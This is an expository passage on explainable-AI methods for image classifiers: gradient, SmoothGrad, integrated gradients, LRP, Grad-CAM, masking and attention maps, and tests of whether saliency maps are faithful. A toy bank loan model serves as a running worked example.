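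A model can also identify a concept correctly for the wrong reason, such as the background of the photo. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, then shuffled the places for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the concept models misidentified 48% to 50%. The concept models made fewer errors because several species share each concept, which weakens the link between a concept and any one background.

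But their average concept error was about 7%, compared with 3% on the original photographs, so g had probably learned to treat the background as evidence about wings and beaks. That is about eight wrong values per bird, and anyone correcting them would have to check all 112 concepts against the picture.

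## How highlight maps of a deep network's input are computed

Most image classifiers lack even the readable last step of a concept or prototype network, but developers can still compute highlight maps for them. The methods differ mainly in how they measure whether part of a picture mattered.

VGG-16, an image classifier common in this research, takes a 224-by-224-pixel picture and returns a score for each of 1,000 classes. Suppose the picture shows a cat beside a dog, and a developer wants to know what produced the score for "cat". The bank's formula is a useful check on each method because its behaviour is fully known. Here, income (A), debt (B) and tenure (C) can each take any value between 0 and 1.

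### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treat a deep network's score as roughly linear close to any one picture, with the gradient supplying the weights. The map is

M(i, j) = max over red, green and blue of |∂S/∂x(i, j)|

where S is the score for "cat" and x(i, j) is one colour value of the pixel in row i and column j. Computing it takes a single backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, continued down to the pixels.

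These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but Simonyan's network was trained without any object locations.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input, which may not be what the reader wants to know. The gradient of the bank's score is (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) for the applicant with all three advantages, but (0, 0, 0.2) for the applicant with none (A = B = C = 0). For the second applicant, it highlights only tenure, even though tenure can never change the decision.

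The gradient is also zero where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the whole output.

A third problem is noise. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, ran VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient changed much faster than the "barbell" score, so a map made from one frame may be of little use for explaining the next.

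### Two ways to clean up the gradient

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the maps of many noisy copies of the picture:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies.

The result depends on whether the software averages signed slopes or their absolute values. With 20% noise, the signed average for the applicant with no advantages is still (0, 0, 0.2), because positive and negative slopes cancel. The average of absolute values is about (0.08, 0.08, 0.2), so income and debt appear. But according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, only the signed version is the exact gradient of a smoothed model. Some noisy copies are impossible inputs, such as an applicant with a debt value below 0. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad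 maps to such out-of-range values.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, on a sample of 200 images. They admit that nobody can tell in advance whether the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map are an artefact or reflect what the network does. Display choices also matter, because a few pixels have such extreme gradients that the rest of the map can look almost entirely black unless the software caps them.

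Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass itself. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output max(0, z). An ordinary backward pass sends a gradient g through such a unit only if z is positive. Guided backpropagation also requires g to be positive:

gradient passed back = g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

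A pixel therefore stands out only if some path connects it to the output through active units and positive slopes, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains. The maps are sharp, but they are no longer gradients of the network's score, and the missing negative evidence can reverse the explanation. Consider the network

0.2 + 0.5·(A − max(0, A − B)) + 0.2·C

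which gives the bank's score for all eight kinds of applicant. For someone with steady income, high debt and short tenure, the true gradient is (0, 0.5, 0.2), since more income would not help and less debt would. But the unit max(0, A − B) lowers the score, so guided backpropagation blocks its gradient. The result is (0.5, 0, 0.2), which marks income and leaves out debt.

The method has trouble separating classes in pictures. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows nearly identical "cat" and "dog" maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog.

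### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid flat spots by collecting slopes along a whole route, from a baseline picture x′ to the actual picture x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t·(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The baseline for images is usually black, so the picture brightens gradually as t goes from 0 to 1. Each pixel's share of the change in the network's output is the average slope of the output with respect to that pixel along the way, multiplied by the pixel's total change.

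Going from the applicant with no advantages to the one with all three, the gradient at point t is (0.5t, 0.5t, 0.2). The average of t is 0.5, so the shares are (0.25, 0.25, 0.2). They add up to 0.7, exactly the rise in score from 0.2 to 0.9. This always holds, because slope times step gives the change in score over each small step, and the steps together make up the whole route:

Σ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

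This property is called completeness, and SHAP also satisfies it. Averaging the slope along the route fixes the flat example above. The slope is 1 for half the route from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half, so x gets 0.5 · 2 = 1.

Software replaces the integral with a sum, usually of 20 to 300 steps. With 20 steps and the slope taken at the end of each step, income's share is 0.2625, which is 5% too high. If the shares don't add up to the change in score, as completeness requires, developers need more steps.

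As with SHAP, the result depends on the baseline. If the refusal of the applicant with no advantages is explained against the applicant with all three, the shares are (−0.25, −0.25, −0.2), and tenure contributes least. With an applicant halfway along every feature as the baseline, the shares become (−0.0625, −0.0625, −0.1), and tenure contributes most. This second set of shares happens to equal the Shapley values for the same applicant among all applicants.

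With a black baseline, any black pixel gets a score of zero because it doesn't change along the route. A map for a black cat on a white sofa would therefore miss most of the cat. One remedy is to average over many baselines from the training data, a method that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls expected gradients.

The route also affects how credit is divided. If income rises first and debt improves afterwards, debt gets the entire 0.5 and income gets nothing. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that every route preserves completeness, but not necessarily symmetry, which requires interchangeable features to get equal shares. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that guarantees symmetry.

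Completeness alone allows some strange answers. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a counterexample that applies directly to the bank example. An applicant with steady income and high debt has the same score, 0.2, as one with neither steady income nor low debt. A route from the second applicant to the first that lowers debt, raises income, and then raises debt again gives income +0.5 and debt −0.5. The shares add up to zero, as completeness requires, but debt gets a negative share even though it is the same at both ends.

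### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's portion again, until it reaches the pixels. Samek and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where everything that flows into a junction also flows out. One common rule for the division is

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ·(wⱼₖ + γ·wⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ·(wᵢₖ + γ·wᵢₖ⁺) ] · Rₖ

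Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, aⱼ is the output of unit j in the layer below, and wⱼₖ is the weight between them. The term wⱼₖ⁺ equals wⱼₖ if the weight is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum in the denominator includes unit k's constant term. A higher γ favours positive contributions.

The small network 0.2 + 0.5·max(0, A + B − 1) + 0.2·C gives the applicant with all three advantages a score of 0.9. LRP first splits this into 0.2 for the constant, 0.5 for the unit and 0.2 for tenure. The unit has three inputs, A = 1, B = 1 and the constant −1, and its 0.5 divides among them as follows:

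| γ | Income | Debt | Unit's constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The total is 0.5 in every row, but income's share can double depending on a setting unrelated to the bank. Engineers usually apply different rules to different layers. According to Samek and colleagues, this rule suits the lower convolutional layers. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses evolutionary optimisation to tune LRP.

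Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose another network first computes a lack of income, u = max(0, 1 − A), and then max(0, B − u). For all incomes and debts between 0 and 1, this equals max(0, A + B − 1). But for the applicant with all three advantages, u is 0 and receives no relevance, so LRP assigns the entire 0.5 to debt and none to income.

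This objection is serious if the aim is to explain the function from inputs to outputs, but weaker if the aim is to describe how a particular network reached its answer, because the two networks calculate their answers differently.

### Grad-CAM

The layers of a convolutional network move small pattern detectors across the picture. The outputs of one detector form a feature map, a coarse grid that shows where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, works with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are likely to be parts of objects. It gives each feature map Aₖ a weight equal to its average gradient over all Z positions in the grid:

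αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The highlight map is the weighted sum, with negative values set to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose that, for the class "cat", a whisker detector has a weight of 0.6 and a floppy-ear detector has a weight of −0.5. At the cat's face their outputs are 2 and 0, so the weighted sum is 1.2 and the map highlights the face. At the dog's head their outputs are 0 and 3, so the sum is −1.5 and the head stays dark. Grad-CAM therefore separates the two animals, whereas guided backpropagation doesn't.

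For VGG-16 the grid has only 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, producing smooth blobs that can look more precise than they are. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. The product shows the cat's stripes but, like the guided backpropagation map, omits negative evidence.

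CAM, which preceded Grad-CAM, required a network's last layers to be arranged in a particular way. Changing VGG-16 to meet this requirement raised its classification error by about three percentage points, whereas Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged. Grad-CAM also located objects better than the plain gradient, with a localization error of 56.5% compared with 61.1%.

Averaging the gradients can hide important evidence. For example, a network's score might rise when a pattern appears on the left and fall when it appears on the right. If the gradients are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, they average to zero, so the feature map for that pattern drops out of the explanation even if it alone produced the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying the map's value at each position by the gradient at that position.

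### Covering parts of the picture

Masking methods use only the network's outputs. Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of the image in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out which parts of a scene mattered to a classifier. The importance of patch p is

Rₚ = S(x) − S(x with p covered)

A 32-by-32-pixel patch that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 · 13 = 169 positions in VGG-16's input, so the map requires 169 runs of the network, plus one on the original picture. If the patch moved one pixel at a time, it would have 37,249 positions.

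Covering one part at a time overstates the combined effect of parts that work together. For the applicant with all three advantages, setting one feature to zero lowers the score by 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0.2 for tenure. These drops add up to 1.2, but setting all three to zero lowers the score by only 0.7, because removing either income or debt removes the whole 0.5 that they add jointly. The method also understates the effect of duplicates. If a picture contains two cats and either one is enough for a high score, covering one changes little, and the map may show neither.

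RISE, another masking method, covers many random parts at once. A pixel's importance is, in effect, the average score of the versions that leave it visible. Applying this to all eight combinations of the same applicant's features gives 0.55 for income, 0.55 for debt and 0.525 for tenure. Only the differences between these numbers are informative, so a colour scale that starts at zero would make the three look almost equally important.

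Other methods search for the most effective mask. They minimise

S(x with m covered) + λ·size(m) + μ·roughness(m)

where m is the mask, and λ and μ penalise masks that are large or ragged. It is also possible to train a second network to predict the mask instantly, but then somebody has to check that network too.

All masking methods must fill the covered area with something. A grey square may itself look like an object, and the score may fall because the training data contained no such pictures. Blurring the area or filling it in with a generative model produces a more natural picture. The choice of filling has the same role as the choice of baseline in integrated gradients.

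### Attention maps

Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and process them through layers of attention. In each layer, every patch collects information from all the patches, using weights that add up to 1. The simplest attention map displays these weights for one layer.

A patch's information may already be mixed with that of others after the first layer, so attention rollout combines the layers:

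rollout = product over all layers of (A + I)/2

Here A is a layer's table of attention weights, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the information each patch carries forward unchanged. For example, a network with two identical layers might process a picture with two patches. The first patch gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to the second, and the second divides its attention equally between the two. After averaging A with I, the rows are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.75). Multiplying the averaged table by itself turns the first row into (0.46, 0.54), so rollout traces 54% of the first patch's final content to the second patch.

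The calculation uses no class score, so the map is the same for "cat" and "dog". A patch can also receive a lot of attention even though later layers ignore its information or count it against the class. Sundararajan and colleagues made a related complaint about older networks, where attention was only one of several routes from input to output. Nguyen and colleagues describe a later method by Chefer and colleagues that combines attention weights with gradients to measure relevance to a particular output.

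### Access, cost and resolution

| Method | Access needed | Work per map | Resolution | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | gradients | 1 backward pass | pixel | none |
| Guided backpropagation | gradients at every ReLU | 1 backward pass | pixel | none |
| SmoothGrad | gradients | about 50 backward passes | pixel | none, but a noise level |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 20 to 300 backward passes | pixel | yes |
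| LRP | every layer's weights and outputs | 1 modified backward pass | pixel | implicitly zero |
| Grad-CAM | one layer's feature maps and gradients | 1 partial backward pass | coarse grid | none |
| Masking | outputs only | 1 run per mask, often hundreds | patch or mask | the filling |
| Attention rollout | attention weights | 1 forward pass | patch | none |

Samek and colleagues timed three of the methods on VGG-16. LRP produced 204.1 maps per second, integrated gradients 5.8 and patch covering 2.4, so a million pictures would take about an hour and twenty minutes with LRP, two days with integrated gradients and nearly five days with patch covering. Speed hardly matters to a doctor with one X-ray, but it does matter to a developer who wants to search a whole data set for suspicious patterns.

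The choice of method often depends on access to the network. An outside auditor who can only send pictures to a company's online service has to use masking, while the company can use any method that suits its network.

### Methods in use for transformers

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and masking work on transformers without modification. Guided backpropagation depends on ReLUs, which many transformers don't have. Nguyen and colleagues consider CAM-type methods unsuitable for vision transformers, which lack the convolutional feature maps that these methods weight.

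Attention rollout works only on plain vision transformers, which keep the same grid of patches in every layer. Many newer designs merge patches between layers. *HiLRP* (2026), which tested 14 existing methods on 10 networks, reports that rollout and methods combining attention with gradients are undefined for these designs. The original form of LRP could not run on any of the modern networks tested.

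Researchers have therefore written new LRP rules for transformers. Early versions covered the attention layers but left out the blocks between them, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). A newer version handles attention and normalisation layers and needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models in the form

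R = x · (modified gradient of the output)

where the modification replaces the usual slopes at certain layers with LRP's rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead runs LRP on the record of operations that software such as PyTorch already keeps for training, so it can follow the calculation one operation at a time.

Leaving out a rule can make the total relevance badly wrong. When *HiLRP* extended attention-aware LRP to five network designs without rules for the steps that shrink the grid, the total fell to exactly zero on four and grew to about three times its correct value on the fifth. Adding the missing rules kept the total within bounds on all five.

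## Whether highlight maps show what the network used

Developers notice when LRP's total relevance falls to zero because they know what the total should be. But a map can have the right total and still mark the wrong pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some researchers use a correct total as a measure of quality, even though methods such as integrated gradients are designed to produce the correct total.

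*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, sets a stricter standard, under which a map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of the pixels that mattered to the network. Many developers have just looked at a few maps and judged whether they seemed sensible. In *XAI-TRIS* (2023), Clark, Wilming and Haufe cite a survey in which one in three papers on explanation methods offered only anecdotal evidence. Several tests now go beyond visual inspection, but they often give conflicting results about which methods are good.

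### Randomising the network

A map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps and their product with Grad-CAM did not change on any of the networks or data sets. Adebayo and colleagues compare these methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a network. Its output can look like a good explanation because objects have outlines.

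In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network to memorise them. The network gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

After randomisation, the signs of the integrated gradients scores were scrambled, but their sizes still traced the object. This happens because a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background always shows up. Similarly, for a loan applicant with steady income, high debt and short tenure (A = 1, B = C = 0), a baseline of all zeros gives debt and tenure scores of zero under any formula the bank might use.

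Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that these results depended partly on the choice of pictures. A digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, in which case similar maps would be correct. They built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one from a particular group. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it marked only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the test is too weak to separate the available methods.

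Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A common measure of the similarity between two maps includes the factor

(2·σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and c is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is near zero too. A method that outputs noise therefore gets an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which probably helps them in this test.

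Binder and colleagues also show that a network with random upper layers is only partly random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens above them. When the team randomised one late layer of a network with connections that skip a layer, its output scores stayed similar, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. Several members of the team helped develop LRP, which scores poorly in the test, but their argument about noise still holds.

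They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether the map responds to the weights at all. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) instead proposes two revised versions of the test. One averages over noisy copies to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes once the whole network is random, rather than comparing pairs of maps.

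*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes passing as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. Guided backpropagation succeeded with the espresso, but it still leaves out negative evidence.

### Removing the marked pixels

If a highlight map shows the pixels a network relies on, deleting them should lower its accuracy more than deleting others. But pictures with deleted pixels look unlike anything in the training data, which can also lower accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures,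 not from missing information.

Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged pictures, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on damaged test pictures. A lower figure means a better map.

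They first tested it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the features in the worst possible order, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to disappear.

The next table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food 101) with 90% of the pixels removed. The last two methods are variants of SmoothGrad. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

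| How the removed pixels were chosen | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|
| (undamaged pictures) | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Four well-known methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest barely reduced the networks' accuracy.

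Another of the team's results is a reason to be cautious about interpreting "worse than random". When they trained networks on bird images with only a tenth of the pixels kept, accuracy was 62.6% with the tenth that integrated gradients ranked highest, 60.3% with the tenth it ranked lowest, and about 38% with a random tenth. It is unlikely that both ends of the ranking held nearly all the useful information. A likelier explanation is that the pattern of holes traces the bird, so the new network can partly recognise the species from the holes. If so, a map can do badly in ROAR because it follows the object closely.

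Retraining also changes the model under test, which matters when features overlap. Suppose again that the applicants with steady income are the same ones who have salaried jobs, and that the bank records both. The bank's model uses income, and a faithful explanation identifies income as the feature used. If ROAR removes income, the retrained model can use the salaried job to make the same decisions. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not drop until every duplicate is removed, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

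The shape of the marked area also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird picture without using any network to choose the pixels. Retrained accuracy was 71.0% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed one rectangle. By ROAR's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation, even though neither pattern contains any information about a network.

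Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet the average score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later benchmark that changes how pixels are removed. To prove that a score can improve without added information, they use a two-pixel picture whose label depends only on the first pixel. Some networks' maps mark the first pixel and others mark the second. Replacing them all with one fixed map that marks the first pixel improves the score, although that map contains no information about any network.

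The blurring results may have another explanation, since blurring can remove noise from a map that was roughly right. The random rectangle result is harder to dismiss. It also casts some doubt on the table's two top-scoring methods, because Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods tend to remove whole objects while the others remove scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on small pictures, where smoothing its own method's maps raised their ROAR score to about Grad-CAM's.

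Removal tests without retraining can give the opposite result. When Binder and colleagues replaced the most highly marked patches with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and LRP did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation is among the best methods in this test, although it fails the original randomisation test and does worse than chance in ROAR at high removal rates. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists choices that affect such results, including the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the network's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one.

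### Planting the answer in the data

Researchers who make the pictures themselves know which pixels carry the label, so they can test a map without deleting anything. Clark and colleagues made 40,000 pictures for each version of their task, with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds, and trained three kinds of model to tell the classes apart. They scored each map by the share of its total importance that fell on the blocks, so a map with 60% there scores 0.6.

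Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods, along with edge filters and random maps. No method was best throughout. When the blocks could appear anywhere at any rotation and the background was smoothed noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods. They warn that the blocks in this version stood out unusually clearly, which may have helped the edge filter. Models with similar accuracy also produced very different maps.

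Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on unsmoothed noise. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a model can use a pixel beside a block to estimate and subtract the noise under the block. Such a pixel is a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves predictions even though it has no relation to the label.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a two-feature example, which works for pixels as follows. An object pixel equals the signal (+1 or −1, depending on the class) plus the lighting. A background pixel equals the lighting alone. The model

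score = object pixel − background pixel

recovers the class perfectly. With a signal of +1 and lighting of 2, the score is 3 − 2 = 1, and with lighting of −2 it is −1 − (−2) = 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so a map of absolute values marks both pixels equally, although the background pixel alone says nothing about the class.

Besides gradients, the methods that give suppressors credit include LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, LRP and counterfactuals, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024). Pixel removal also gives them credit, so it can't serve as a neutral test here. Scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output avoids the problem in this example, because the background pixel gets a score of zero. Clark and colleagues found that two deep-network methods designed partly to handle suppressors did well on their linear task but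 less well on most of the other tasks.

Whether the usual maps are wrong depends on what they are meant to show. If someone edits only the background pixel, the score changes, so a map that marks this pixel correctly shows what the model computes. But if the lighting changes in the real scene, both pixels change together and the score stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use such cases to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

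The planted-data benchmarks therefore seem to be stronger evidence about how people misread maps than about whether maps are faithful. Misreading can still do harm. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model corrects for age, and an explanation highlights age. A doctor might then reject a sound model, or wrongly conclude that age affects the disease.

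### Comparing maps with radiologists

For medical images, another possible standard is what experts mark. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. They measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped the outlines and how often a map's highest point fell inside the outline. A separate group of radiologists did the same task as a human benchmark.

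Grad-CAM generally located the conditions best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small conditions and those with complex shapes, as one would expect from a method that enlarges a coarse grid. Grad-CAM's maps also tended to be more accurate when the network was more confident.

This is good evidence that doctors shouldn't use the maps to find the edges of a disease, but much weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful. Suppose a network recognises pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful map would mark the label and score worse than an unfaithful map that marked the lung. Expert ratings have the same limit. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study of collapsed lungs in which physicians rated attention-based maps above Grad-CAM maps, but a physician can judge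 only whether a map looks medically right.

An audit of mammogram classifiers, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), tests whether the classifier uses the lesion separately from whether the map highlights it. To measure use, it fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and records how far the classifier's score drops. It then subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If filling in the lesion lowers the score by 0.9 and filling in the other regions lowers it by 0.2 on average, the classifier's reliance on the lesion is 0.7.

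To test the map, the audit removes between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels, once starting with the most highly marked and once with the least. If the map is faithful, the first removal should cause a larger drop. The audit also uses two other controls, a filter that finds small bright spots without a classifier and networks with random weights. If the filter misses lesions in dense breasts as often as a map does, the cause may be the image. This design still has the general problems of removal tests, but it can distinguish a bad map from a bad classifier, which comparison with radiologists alone cannot do.

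### Redrawing a map without changing the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, changed pictures too slightly for people to notice. The network gave the same labels as before, but the maps highlighted quite different regions. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, made maps resemble almost any target they chose while keeping the network's outputs nearly constant.

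The small network that reproduces the bank's scores,

0.2 + 0.5·max(0, A + B − 1) + 0.2·C

shows how this is possible when the features can take any value between 0 and 1. An applicant with A = 0.5, B = 0.49 and C = 0 scores 0.2, and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.2). Raising B to 0.51 moves the score only to 0.205, but the gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). The bank refuses the loan in both cases, while the explanation switches from tenure alone to mostly income and debt.

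A deep network's output has a huge number of kinks, where its slope changes abruptly, and someone who can search for them has many ways to change a highlight map. Dombrowski and colleagues trace this vulnerability to how sharply the network's output curves, and they found that replacing the kinks with smooth bends made the maps harder to manipulate.

Both gradients in the loan example are correct, so if the map is only a record of local slopes, the instability arguably comes from the network rather than the method. Such a map is less useful to a reader who wants to know why the bank refused, since the reason presumably didn't change when debt improved by 0.02. These attacks are deliberate, so they don't show how unstable maps are in ordinary use. They matter most when the person who supplies the map would benefit from a misleading explanation.

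### The dispute over attention weights

Attention maps differ from other highlight maps because the weights they display are part of the network's calculation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention Is Not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text and then take a weighted average over its words. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. For many texts, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

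This can happen whenever several words carry similar information. If two words each have a value of 0.8, their weighted average is 0.8 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Such overlap is likely in recurrent networks, because the numbers that represent one word include information about its neighbours.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes its weights from the same parameters for every text. They trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, which was harder. They also gave the weights to a simpler model that reads each word without its context. The original weights helped that model more than the deliberately altered ones did, so they contained information about the words. On some of the data sets, equal weights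 for every word worked about as well as learned ones, so those data sets could not show whether attention explains predictions.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter argue convincingly that attention weights are not arbitrary, and that one plausible account of a decision can be useful even if others exist. But someone who wants the single true account of what the network relied on cannot get it from the weights alone. Nguyen and colleagues report that later work on vision transformers also found that attention by itself can mislead.

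### The watermark on the horse pictures

Despite these problems, maps have exposed real faults. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) examined an older type of model, not a deep network, that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs with high accuracy. For some pictures, an LRP map marked the bottom left corner, where a photographer's source tag appeared. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and apparently nobody had noticed. A deep network's maps for the same kind of picture marked the horse and rider.

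They then removed the tag from the picture, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse. This check answers most of the objections to maps. The highlight in the corner could have been noise, or the tag could have been a suppressor, which Wilming and colleagues point out that explanation methods don't distinguish from a misleading cue like this one. The edits and a count of the tags in the data ruled out both. The map helped by suggesting where to look in a collection of nearly 10,000 pictures.

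Even a faithful map shows only where the evidence was, not why it mattered. As Nguyen and colleagues note, a mark on a bird's head doesn't show whether the network responded to the beak or just to a bright patch. The map also doesn't show how pieces of evidence combine. For the loan applicant with all three advantages and a baseline of all zeros, integrated gradients assigns 0.25 to income, 0.25 to debt and 0.2 to tenure. A different bank that used the score 0.2 + 0.25·A + 0.25·B + 0.2·C would produce the same shares. But if the applicant's debt became high, the first bank's score would fall to 0.4 and it would refuse the loan, while the second bank's score would fall to 0.65 and it would still approve the loan.

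## What the four categories become for large language models

The bank's model returns one score, and an image classifier returns one label. A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, software picks one token, and the network runs again on the prompt plus everything written so far. A 500-token answer therefore comes from 500 separate outputs.

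Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads an application and writes the applicant a letter. There is no longer a single score to explain. One reader may ask why the letter contains the word "refuse", and another why it describes the debt as "worrying". Each word the model writes also becomes part of the input for later words. Once the letter begins with "Unfortunately", a refusal is nearly certain, so explaining the refusal involves, in large part, explaining what produced that first word.

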